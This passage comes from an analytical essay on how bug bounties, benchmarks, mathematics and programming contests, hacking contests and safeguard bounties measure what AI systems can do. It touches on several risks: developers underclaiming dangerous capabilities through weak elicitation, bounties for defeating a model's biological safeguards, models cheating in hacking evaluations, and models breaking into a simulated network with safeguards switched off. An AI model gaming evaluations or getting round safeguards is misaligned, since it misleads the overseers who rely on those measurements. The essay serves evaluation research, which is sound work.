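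DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task and contrasted this with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because demonstrating a flaw and patching it count as separate tasks, and each is counted again for every team that succeeds. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each, but only 70 flaws were planted. Dividing the spending by the 54 flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw, which overstates the cost of running a single system because seven systems were searching for the same flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported spending $181 per competition point.

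The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers had discovered independently. We can't calculate a success rate for these because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. The same is true of a follow-up in which DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to search important open-source software. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but they had proposed the projects themselves.

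### Old bounties as a test

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 bounties, worth $10 to $30,485, that organisations had paid to human researchers. Eight AI agents had up to three attempts each at finding a flaw, exploiting one that the researchers had described, and patching one. The benchmark records every failure and tests all the agents on the same targets.

The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex running the model o3, succeeded in 12.5% of tasks, for awards totalling $3,720. When given descriptions of the flaws, it patched 90% of them. Reporting only the patching result would give a very different impression of the agent's security skills. These agents date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. On CyberGym, another benchmark for finding flaws, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to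 Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Dollar totals make the results vivid but harder to compare. Claude Code and Codex with the smaller model o4-mini each found two flaws, but the awards came to $1,350 for Claude Code and $2,400 for Codex. Zhang and colleagues also write that agents completed $69,508 of patching work, but that figure adds up the totals of all eight agents, so it counts the same award as many as eight times. The highest total for a single agent was $14,422.

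### Money paid and money imagined

The awards are what buyers once paid people for the same work, and nobody paid these agents. To earn an award on a live programme, an agent would have to find the flaw before anyone else and convince an owner who would rather not pay. Using past awards to value the agents' work also assumes that prices would stay the same, but companies would soon offer less if AI systems could find such flaws for a few dollars each.

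OpenAI's SWE-Lancer tests models on over 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid people more than $1 million in total. When the benchmark launched in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, in which a model picks the best of several technical proposals. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports estimated earnings of $403,000 for these results. No client would have paid that sum for the same work, because some of it comes from choosing between other people's proposals, and automated tests, not clients, judged the code. METR showed AI-written changes to project maintainers and found that code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to use it.

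*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) judges AI work by a standard closer to a client's. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

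That result is too old to describe today's agents, but the evaluation method still matters for interpreting newer scores. The evaluators knew which version was the professional's, so any prejudice against AI work could have lowered the scores. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other over 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement will be a more useful check once agents pass more often. The projects also exclude work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

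### What happened to the bounty programmes

A bounty works as a test only while someone has time to check the reports. Checking them became a strain for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. For years, more than 15% of reports were valid, but the rate fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in plausible but false reports written by AI. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026.

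The incentives explain why false reports kept coming. Confirmed flaws earned about $1,150 on average, so even a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $57 to its sender, and with AI it took very little effort to write. Most of the burden of a bad report fell on the maintainers. With a $100 entry fee, reports with less than about a 9% chance of success would have lost money on average. Stenberg considered charging a fee but decided it would be hard to administer internationally and would put off some honest researchers.

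Within three months the false reports had largely stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that 15% to 16% were valid, and that almost all showed signs of AI use. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better tools were a large part of the reason.

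Valid reports also caused a problem, because twice as many reports with three times the success rate meant about six times as many real flaws to fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026 because, HackerOne said, AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The programming platform Node.js then paused its bounty because the fund had paid for it, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The curl team took no reports in July, and since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). A model's score based on the confirmed flaws it found in curl would have dropped to zero in July, whatever the model could do.

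### Reported, confirmed and fixed

The largest public record of flaws found by AI comes from Anthropic, which has used its Claude models to search open-source software. Much of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described an analysis of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

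Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes for the same date, 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The count of 629 includes patches by maintainers who never replied to the report. The figure of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for customers' attention. But even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

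The other 88% were not necessarily false. A patch is good evidence that a flaw is real, because maintainers have to spend time on it, but patches arrive late and depend on how many people work on the project. Anthropic calls patches a lagging measure, but a more reliable one than its own confirmation rate.

The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic chose and engaged those firms. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the rate also counts real bugs that someone had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request.

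The curl team checked 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The scanner's success rate was therefore 91% if any real bug counts as a success, or 11% if only security flaws count. curl is one well-tested project and can't represent hundreds of others.

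The ledger does help protect against selective reporting. Before Anthropic reveals the full details of each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from those details. If anyone later changed the details, the code would no longer match. Withdrawn findings also stay on the list. A developer could record its attempts in a bounty programme in the same way, including failed ones.

### What an unclaimed bounty means

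In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter argued that an unclaimed bounty suggests that informed people expected success to cost more than the prize, even if someone could have claimed it. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s. A searcher who expects to collect the prize B should try if sB is greater than c, or equivalently if B is greater than c/s, the expected cost of one success.

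If a bounty pays $20,000 and an attempt costs $400, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 2%. If the prize goes unclaimed for a year, capable searchers apparently thought their chances were lower than that. This assumes that they knew about the bounty, had time to try, trusted the sponsor to pay and could not sell the flaw for more elsewhere. They must also have judged their chances correctly. The same assumptions apply to bounties on AI models' safeguards.

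The conclusion also goes out of date as attempts become cheaper. If an attempt costs $400 and the true success rate is 0.5%, a success costs $80,000 on average, and the prize is not worth pursuing. If a new model cuts the cost of an attempt to $4, that average falls to $800, and the bounty attracts searchers even though the software is no safer.

A tester who knows how many attempts failed can estimate the success rate directly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures have not ruled out at 95% confidence:

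p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 150 failures, the limit is about 2%. The sponsor of an open bounty usually can't do this calculation, because people who fail rarely report it.

The formula requires attempts that are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the 150 attempts are ten near-identical runs of each of 15 approaches, they may provide little more evidence than 15 independent attempts, which would raise the limit to about 18%. Even when the limit is low, someone who makes many more attempts may still succeed. A true rate of 0.5% would produce 150 straight failures 47% of the time, but 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include at least one success.

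The limit applies only to the system that made the attempts. In BountyBench, o3 found none of the 40 flaws when it ran in the researchers' own harness, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 7%. In OpenAI's Codex harness, the same model found five, or 12.5%. Luck could explain the gap, since all five successes would fall in the same harness one time in 16 even if the choice of harness had no effect. But a tester using only the first harness could easily have underestimated the model. Codex with o3 also refused on safety grounds 14% of the time, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the work.

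## Live contests with new problems

A live contest reveals some failed attempts, which a bug bounty does not, because every entrant gets the same new problems and an unsolved one lowers the score. Since 2025, AI systems have matched or beaten nearly all human competitors on problems from leading mathematics and programming contests. But the winner of the Konwinski Prize, a contest designed to prevent cheating on a coding benchmark, scored 7.5% when the best score on that benchmark was ten times higher.

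### What a contest controls

A model can't recall the answers to new problems, although a new problem can still resemble an old one. Entrants also have the same deadline and judges. The human results help show how good a model's score is, since full marks mean more when hardly any of the best students get them.

A time limit restricts a person more than a company, which can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Extra attempts make at least one correct answer much more likely, as with retries on a benchmark, but the system then has to recognise which answer is correct. A programming contest makes this easier, because the judge reports whether each submission passed and an entrant can try again. In a mathematics contest, the system has to choose which proof to hand in without this feedback.

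The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, compares submitting the best of a system's several attempts to several students working separately and then submitting the best of their solutions. That makes it unfair to compare the system with a single student. A customer needs to know how many attempts the result took and what they cost, even though making several attempts doesn't make the result false.

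### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced the K Prize in December 2024. *Konwinski Prize* (Konwinski, 2024) lists one of its aims as to "measure how AI coders perform when they can't cheat". As in SWE-bench, a program had to fix real problems that people had reported in open-source software. According to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025), the 616 teams had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025, before the organisers started collecting the test problems. Entrants therefore could not have trained their systems on those problems.

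Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the contest and $50,000 with a score of 7.5%, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. *New AI coding challenge just released their first results* reports that the top scores at the time were 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full SWE-bench.

Contamination probably explains much less than the whole gap of 67.5 points. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the full SWE-bench that reviewers screened to remove unclear and unfair tasks. Its top score is 41 points higher than the full set's. Easier tasks and differences in which systems developers tested on each set are likelier reasons for this than contamination, since both sets were public. If the prize's problems were about as hard as those in the full SWE-bench, the fair comparison is with the full set's top score of 34%, which leaves 26.5 points to explain.

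Limits on the entrants explain some of the remaining difference in scores from SWE-bench, which imposes no such limits. Konwinski told TechCrunch (*A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*) that the contest "runs offline with limited compute", which favours smaller and open models. He added that the scores would have been different if the big labs had entered their biggest models.

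Konwinski didn't know whether contamination or harder problems had caused the gap, and expected later rounds to show which. As of early December 2026, no results from a later round appear to be public. To separate the two causes, testers could run one system under the same limits on old and new problems of similar difficulty. They could then run a large model on the new problems with and without the limits.

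The contest lowered the estimate of what small offline systems could do with unfamiliar code, but it gave no estimate for the large commercial models whose benchmark scores were most in doubt. OpenAI's audit, which found that such models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified's solutions, is better evidence about them.

### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. Each answer is a full proof worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, from complete solutions to the first five problems. That was exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Five students got full marks.

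Only Google officially entered the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score. OpenAI ran its own test on the problems and had three former medallists grade the proofs, according to an AFP report carried by Zira Daily. OpenAI's stated conditions were close to the students', with sessions of the same length and no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind gave its model a collection of solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, according to Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

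Some of the olympiad's markers, known as coordinators, distrusted claims of official grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot, but doesn't name the companies. Normally, coordinators keep marks consistent by using a confidential marking scheme and consulting the team leaders and each other. Another grader's account, *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and asks for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

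The marks were probably right, because both companies published their proofs for anyone to check. One reader read three from each company and thought all six would most likely earn full marks. But a correct proof doesn't show how many others the company discarded. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used, whether people had helped and whether the results could be reproduced.

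The companies also clashed over when to announce. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the organisers had asked them to wait until 28 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, just after the closing ceremony, and DeepMind followed two days later. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying the company had held back because the IMO's board wanted experts to verify the results and the students to be celebrated first.

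OpenAI had not entered the IMO, which matters more for judging the evidence than the timing, which mattered mainly to the students. If its model had scored only 15, the company could have withheld the result, whereas the IMO publishes every student's marks, even zeros.

The results were much better than those of models already on sale. Riehl reports that none of five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, produced a completely correct solution to any of the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one solution when it could submit the best of four attempts. Epoch AI was not surprised by the gold-level scores, because DeepMind's system had already done well on the American olympiad's problems and earlier models had come close to solving some of them. The IMO mostly confirmed the capability estimates of people who had followed those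 tests, but raised the estimates of anyone who had looked only at the scores of released models.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, each reported 42 points out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students matched that score (GMA Network, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*). RedNote's entry was the lightest model in its family (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and the models had to answer within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. These conditions were clearer than those of 2025, but a time limit alone does not restrict computing power or parallel attempts.

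Other models apparently did as well without entering. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four systems, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and reported 42 points for each. But *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), which describes a test by the coding-tool maker Cline, gives Kimi K3 only 35 points, with 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Claude Fable 5. The seven-point disagreement over Kimi K3 is as large as the gap between the gold-level scores of 2025 and full marks. Different settings, graders or numbers of attempts could explain it.

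Cline lists each model's best score, which favours models whose results vary a lot. It also gives prices. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents, while Claude's 41 points cost about $17.

The 2026 contest therefore confirmed an ability that several models already had. It also can't rank the systems that score 42, so a test can become too easy even when its problems are new.

Full marks are also weak evidence of ability in mathematical research. First Proof tests AI on research problems it hasn't seen before, and in June 2026 the best system solved six out of ten, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* puts that system's score at six or seven and reports that the system could consult other companies' models when stuck. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000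 in fees. These scores are a poor guide to later systems, but they show how a developer could overclaim by presenting an olympiad medal as proof that its model can do research.

### Programming finals

The next table compares AI systems with human competitors in four programming contests. Most of the results come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

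| Contest | System | Result | Place among the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder finals 2025, heuristics | OpenAI | Score not reported | Second |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2025 | OpenAI | Gold-medal level | Sixth |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Would have been first |
| ICPC 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | Would have been second |
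| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithms | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | First |

At the ICPC finals, university teams have five hours to solve the problems. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* (2025) reports that the AI systems worked separately from the teams but under the organisers' rules and supervision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI said it had the same time and problem sheet as the students and that an official judge checked its answers. Google DeepMind (2025) placed itself second by comparing its result with the human ranking.

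OpenAI's perfect score came from a group of models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses time, including penalties for wrong submissions, only to break ties. Repeated failures on a problem therefore have little effect on a team's rank if it eventually solves the problem. GPT-5's result is more useful to customers because the model was already commercially available, though OpenAI may have used far more computing power on each problem than they would.

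This came only two months after the Konwinski Prize's 7.5% result. The two results are compatible because the contests tested different systems on different work. An ICPC problem is a self-contained puzzle with an exact specification, while fixing a reported bug requires finding the fault in a large body of other people's code. Treating 7.5% as the limit of AI programming would have badly understated what AI systems could do.

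The 2026 AtCoder match was an exhibition at an event OpenAI sponsored. OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access and used a small harness to apply more computing power to the problems. It had placed second the year before in a different division, so the two results don't measure progress on the same task.

Tests on old problems had led OpenAI to overestimate the system's speed. OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev said that it usually solved all the problems of an earlier contest in under an hour. In the live final, it solved every problem but needed about three hours for the fourth and longer for the fifth, after several failed attempts at both. Contamination could have made the old problems easier, but Minaiev also said that the fourth and fifth were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen.

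### Which results get announced

A developer can overclaim using only true results by entering many contests and publicising only the wins. Suppose one developer's system wins 30% of the contests it enters and another's wins 80%. If each enters one contest and has to publish the result, a win is 2.7 times as likely to come from the stronger system. If each quietly enters five and announces only its best result, the weaker system has a win to announce 83% of the time and the stronger one almost always does. An announced win is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from the stronger system, so it is very weak evidence of which one a customer has bought.

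There is no evidence that OpenAI or DeepMind hid a loss in this way. OpenAI's weak result at the 2024 informatics olympiad, in the 49th percentile, is public. But readers can't rule out hidden losses when a company runs the test itself and decides afterwards whether to report the result.

One remedy is preregistration, in which a developer names the system and the conditions before seeing the problems, and the organisers publish the result whatever it is. Organisers can also run the systems themselves, as the Konwinski Prize did. Metaculus runs its own standard bots in its forecasting tournaments.

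The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, included a track for AI models in 2026. Companies had to register in advance and finish the tasks in six-hour windows. Under the contest's rules (IOAI, 2026), a jury verifies how the models produced their answers. A model that the public can't use gets a ranking but no award.

IOAI's *AI Model Track* explains that most companies can enter one model free but must pay €25,000 for each extra one, and that all entered models appear on a combined leaderboard. A company that entered ten variants to advertise the best would pay €225,000 and have the other nine listed too. The jury is less independent than it could be because each company may nominate a member, subject to the organisers' approval. The organisers also publish only percentiles and keep the models' private scores confidential.

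The informatics olympiad has moved more slowly. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) report that AI companies were invited to compete on site in 2025 through sponsorship talks that bypassed its international committee. One member cited the backlash against the IMO as a warning. By February 2026, the committee planned to discuss an AI competition run "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025", according to IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026).

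Even if a developer registers for each contest, it can enter six and advertise its results from only two. To correct for that, readers would need a public list of every contest the system entered.

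## Prizes for finding dangerous capabilities

A developer that enters its model in a programming contest wants a high score. But it may prefer a low score on a test of whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, because a high score can oblige it to add safeguards, delay a release or limit who may use the model. The danger with such tests is therefore underclaiming, which means stating that a system can do less than it can.

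A developer can understate a model's capabilities without falsifying anything by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test. A poor harness or a small computing budget will keep the score down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has argued that nobody yet understands how much a model's performance will improve after its release as tools and prompts get better.

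One verified break-in proves that an AI system can break in, whereas a failed attempt may be due only to the tester's harness. A prize pays outsiders to look for stronger results. Taking the best of many results exaggerates what a customer should expect, but it is the right approach for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can also choose whichever harness works best.

Developers don't always want a low score on these tests. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which covers attacks on well-defended systems without human help. A reputation for powerful models can also help sell security products.

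### Palisade's hacking contests

The case for elicitation prizes draws on examples of evaluations that underestimated models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a Meta benchmark with originally reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory attack. Google's Project Zero team modified the agent and reached 100% and 76%. On another benchmark, Palisade Research, the nonprofit where Petrov and Volkov work, raised GPT-4o's success rate from a reported 40% to 92% in five weeks. A single team made each improvement without a contest, so the examples support better elicitation but not crowdsourcing specifically.

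Palisade then tried crowdsourcing. In March 2025, it and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, set 20 challenges in code-breaking and in working out what a program does without its source code. AI agents working without human help competed against human teams for 48 hours for a $7,500 prize pool. In this kind of contest, called capture the flag, each challenge hides a string of text that entrants can normally find only by solving it, so the scoring is hard to cheat. A week later, some of the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest whose 62 challenges were more varied.

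| Agent | Run by | First contest: solved, of 20 | Place among 403 teams | Cyber Apocalypse: solved, of 62 | Place among about 8,100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up | 19 | 20th | 20 | 859th |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21st | 5 | 2,496th |
| FCT | An AI lab | 19 | 30th | Did not enter | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 | 33rd | Did not enter | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34th | Did not enter | – |
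| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | 65th | Did not enter | – |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66th | 2 | 3,199th |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | – | 3 | 2,953rd |

Petrov and Volkov write that the first contest highlights the power of crowdsourcing, but Palisade could have found the same maximum alone. Its off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, given instructions for such puzzles, solved 19 challenges, as many as any outside entry. Palisade's older agent, React&Plan, solved 14, which suggests that the challenges were easier than intended, because Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that it would solve about half. The contest also couldn't show which harness was best, because four agents tied at 19. CAI's makers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, and Imperturbable's maker had spent 17.

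Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for the proposal. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent and finished ahead of about 89% of the registered teams. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. Anyone relying on Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do. Still, the comparison rests on a single outside entrant, and Palisade could presumably have fixed its harness itself, since it was able to identify the fault.

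The $7,500 understates what the results cost. CAI won $750 as the best AI entrant, or $1.50 per hour of development, so its makers evidently had other reasons for building it. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, but none entered. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies can prove themselves in other ways, such as bug bounty rankings. A contest therefore gives only a lower limit on what existing systems can do, and that limit depends on who enters.

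Entrants can still exaggerate an AI's capabilities in a contest designed to keep them from being understated. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI ranked sixth overall in the first three hours, after which its makers paused it. It finished 20th, behind 19 human teams.

Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse results that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median human participant about an hour. They describe agents as able to "reliably" solve such challenges, although a 50% chance means failing half the time. The one-hour figure is also uncertain because Hack The Box timed people from opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Any breaks they took make the times longer, and the times for hard challenges come only from people good enough to finish.

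The estimate soon went out of date. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute calculated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, that length grows nearly sixfold in a year.

### Buying tests and tools

A government can also pay for the tests and tools used to elicit a model's capabilities, rather than for the score. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered bounties for new tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, the tools and procedures that help a model plan its work and recover from errors. If the institute accepted a proposal for a test, it gave the applicant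 £2,000 for computing. It expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful finished test, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development.

These terms reward careful work, whereas a prize for the highest score also rewards entrants who ignore signs that the model cheated. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so this is a real risk. Buying the tools also lets the institute use them on unreleased models that entrants in an open contest could not get.

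### A jump found without a prize

The most dramatic recent finding about dangerous capabilities came from a curated test. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in, so a model could not have memorised an intended solution. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the first model to get through an easier, weakly defended network succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

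GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true success rate on this network is at least 78% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). Success against a real company would be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the result does not show what a member of the public could do.

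A second curated test showed a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any top-tier challenges, so the test can still measure further progress.

A prize would have added little to the successes on Zero Energy, but it could help explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The model may have lacked the ability or needed a better harness, and a reward for getting it through the network would encourage outsiders to find out which. But entrants would need a capable model without its safeguards. Palisade avoided this problem by setting self-contained puzzles, but an organiser who wanted a more realistic test would have to restrict who could enter.

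### Bounties on safeguards

OpenAI pays people to test its models' biological safeguards through bounties, but restricts who can enter. In the first round, in July 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat the safeguards on all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers, using a single approach. In July 2026, OpenAI made the scheme a continuing private programme and raised the top prize to $50,000. Applicants describe their experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5 round covered all findings and communications.

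OpenAI has good reason for secrecy, since a successful entry shows how to get dangerous information. But if winners aren't allowed to speak and OpenAI publishes no results, outsiders can't tell whether anyone claimed the bounty, so the lack of news should not change their estimate of how strong the safeguards are. The larger prize is also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI may have offered it because nobody won the smaller one, or because it thinks a failure in a newer model would do more harm.

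The July 2026 announcement gives no results from earlier rounds. Without revealing any method, OpenAI could report how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. Those figures would still describe only the people OpenAI had selected.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Researchers have asked forecasters to estimate how much harm would follow from AI capabilities in biology, which hacking contests and safeguard bounties don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting experiments.

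Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 the test and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025. Someone who held both median views, a 0.3% overall risk and a 1.5% risk if AI reached the threshold, could put the chance of AI reaching it by early 2026, the date in the question, at no more than 20% (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). A group's medians need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be, but the calculation shows how unlikely the experts thought it was that AI would reach the threshold by then.

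This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. The experts were answering a hypothetical question and may have imagined a future in which AI had also improved in many other ways. A model can also do well on written questions about experiments without being much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

### Why markets suit catastrophes badly

In principle, a prediction market would reward anyone who noticed that the experts were wrong about AI's progress. This could work for bets on whether AI will pass a particular test, because the result would settle the bet, but it would work badly for bets on the epidemic itself, partly because such epidemics are so rare. If the annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of a century without one would be 74%, and if the risk were 1.5%, the chance would still be 22%. It could therefore take more than a century to find out which estimate was better.

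The price also might not show which of the two estimates, 0.3% or 1.5%, is closer to the truth. Someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay at most about 96 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, nobody has a reason to pay more than 96 cents for No, so Yes could stay at 4 cents under either estimate. The contract would also be hard to settle, because investigators may never agree on whether an outbreak was natural or human-caused.

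A trader who buys Yes must also be able to collect and spend the winnings. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a trader would have only a 10% chance of collecting afterwards. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 0.1 cents to that trader instead of 1 cent. A worse disaster lowers the chance of collecting, so the price understates its probability more. This objection has little force for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, since the exchange would probably still work, but it is decisive for human extinction, because no buyer could be paid.

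Even a working market could make matters worse by paying people who cause harm. At 0.3 cents per contract, a $10 bet would pay over $3,000 and a $10,000 bet over $3 million, if anyone would sell that many. Traders have apparently manipulated bitcoin prices for smaller payoffs. The market could also spread dangerous knowledge. The most valuable information for a trader would be that a particular method works, and other people could infer from a sudden rise in the price that there was something to find.

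A market price could also become inaccurate because people act on it. In one scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With stronger protections on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. If governments required those measures in response to a price of 1.25 cents, traders who had bought at that price would lose money on average.

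### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure part of the risk directly by giving people a model and seeing what they manage to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and another 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks representing the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

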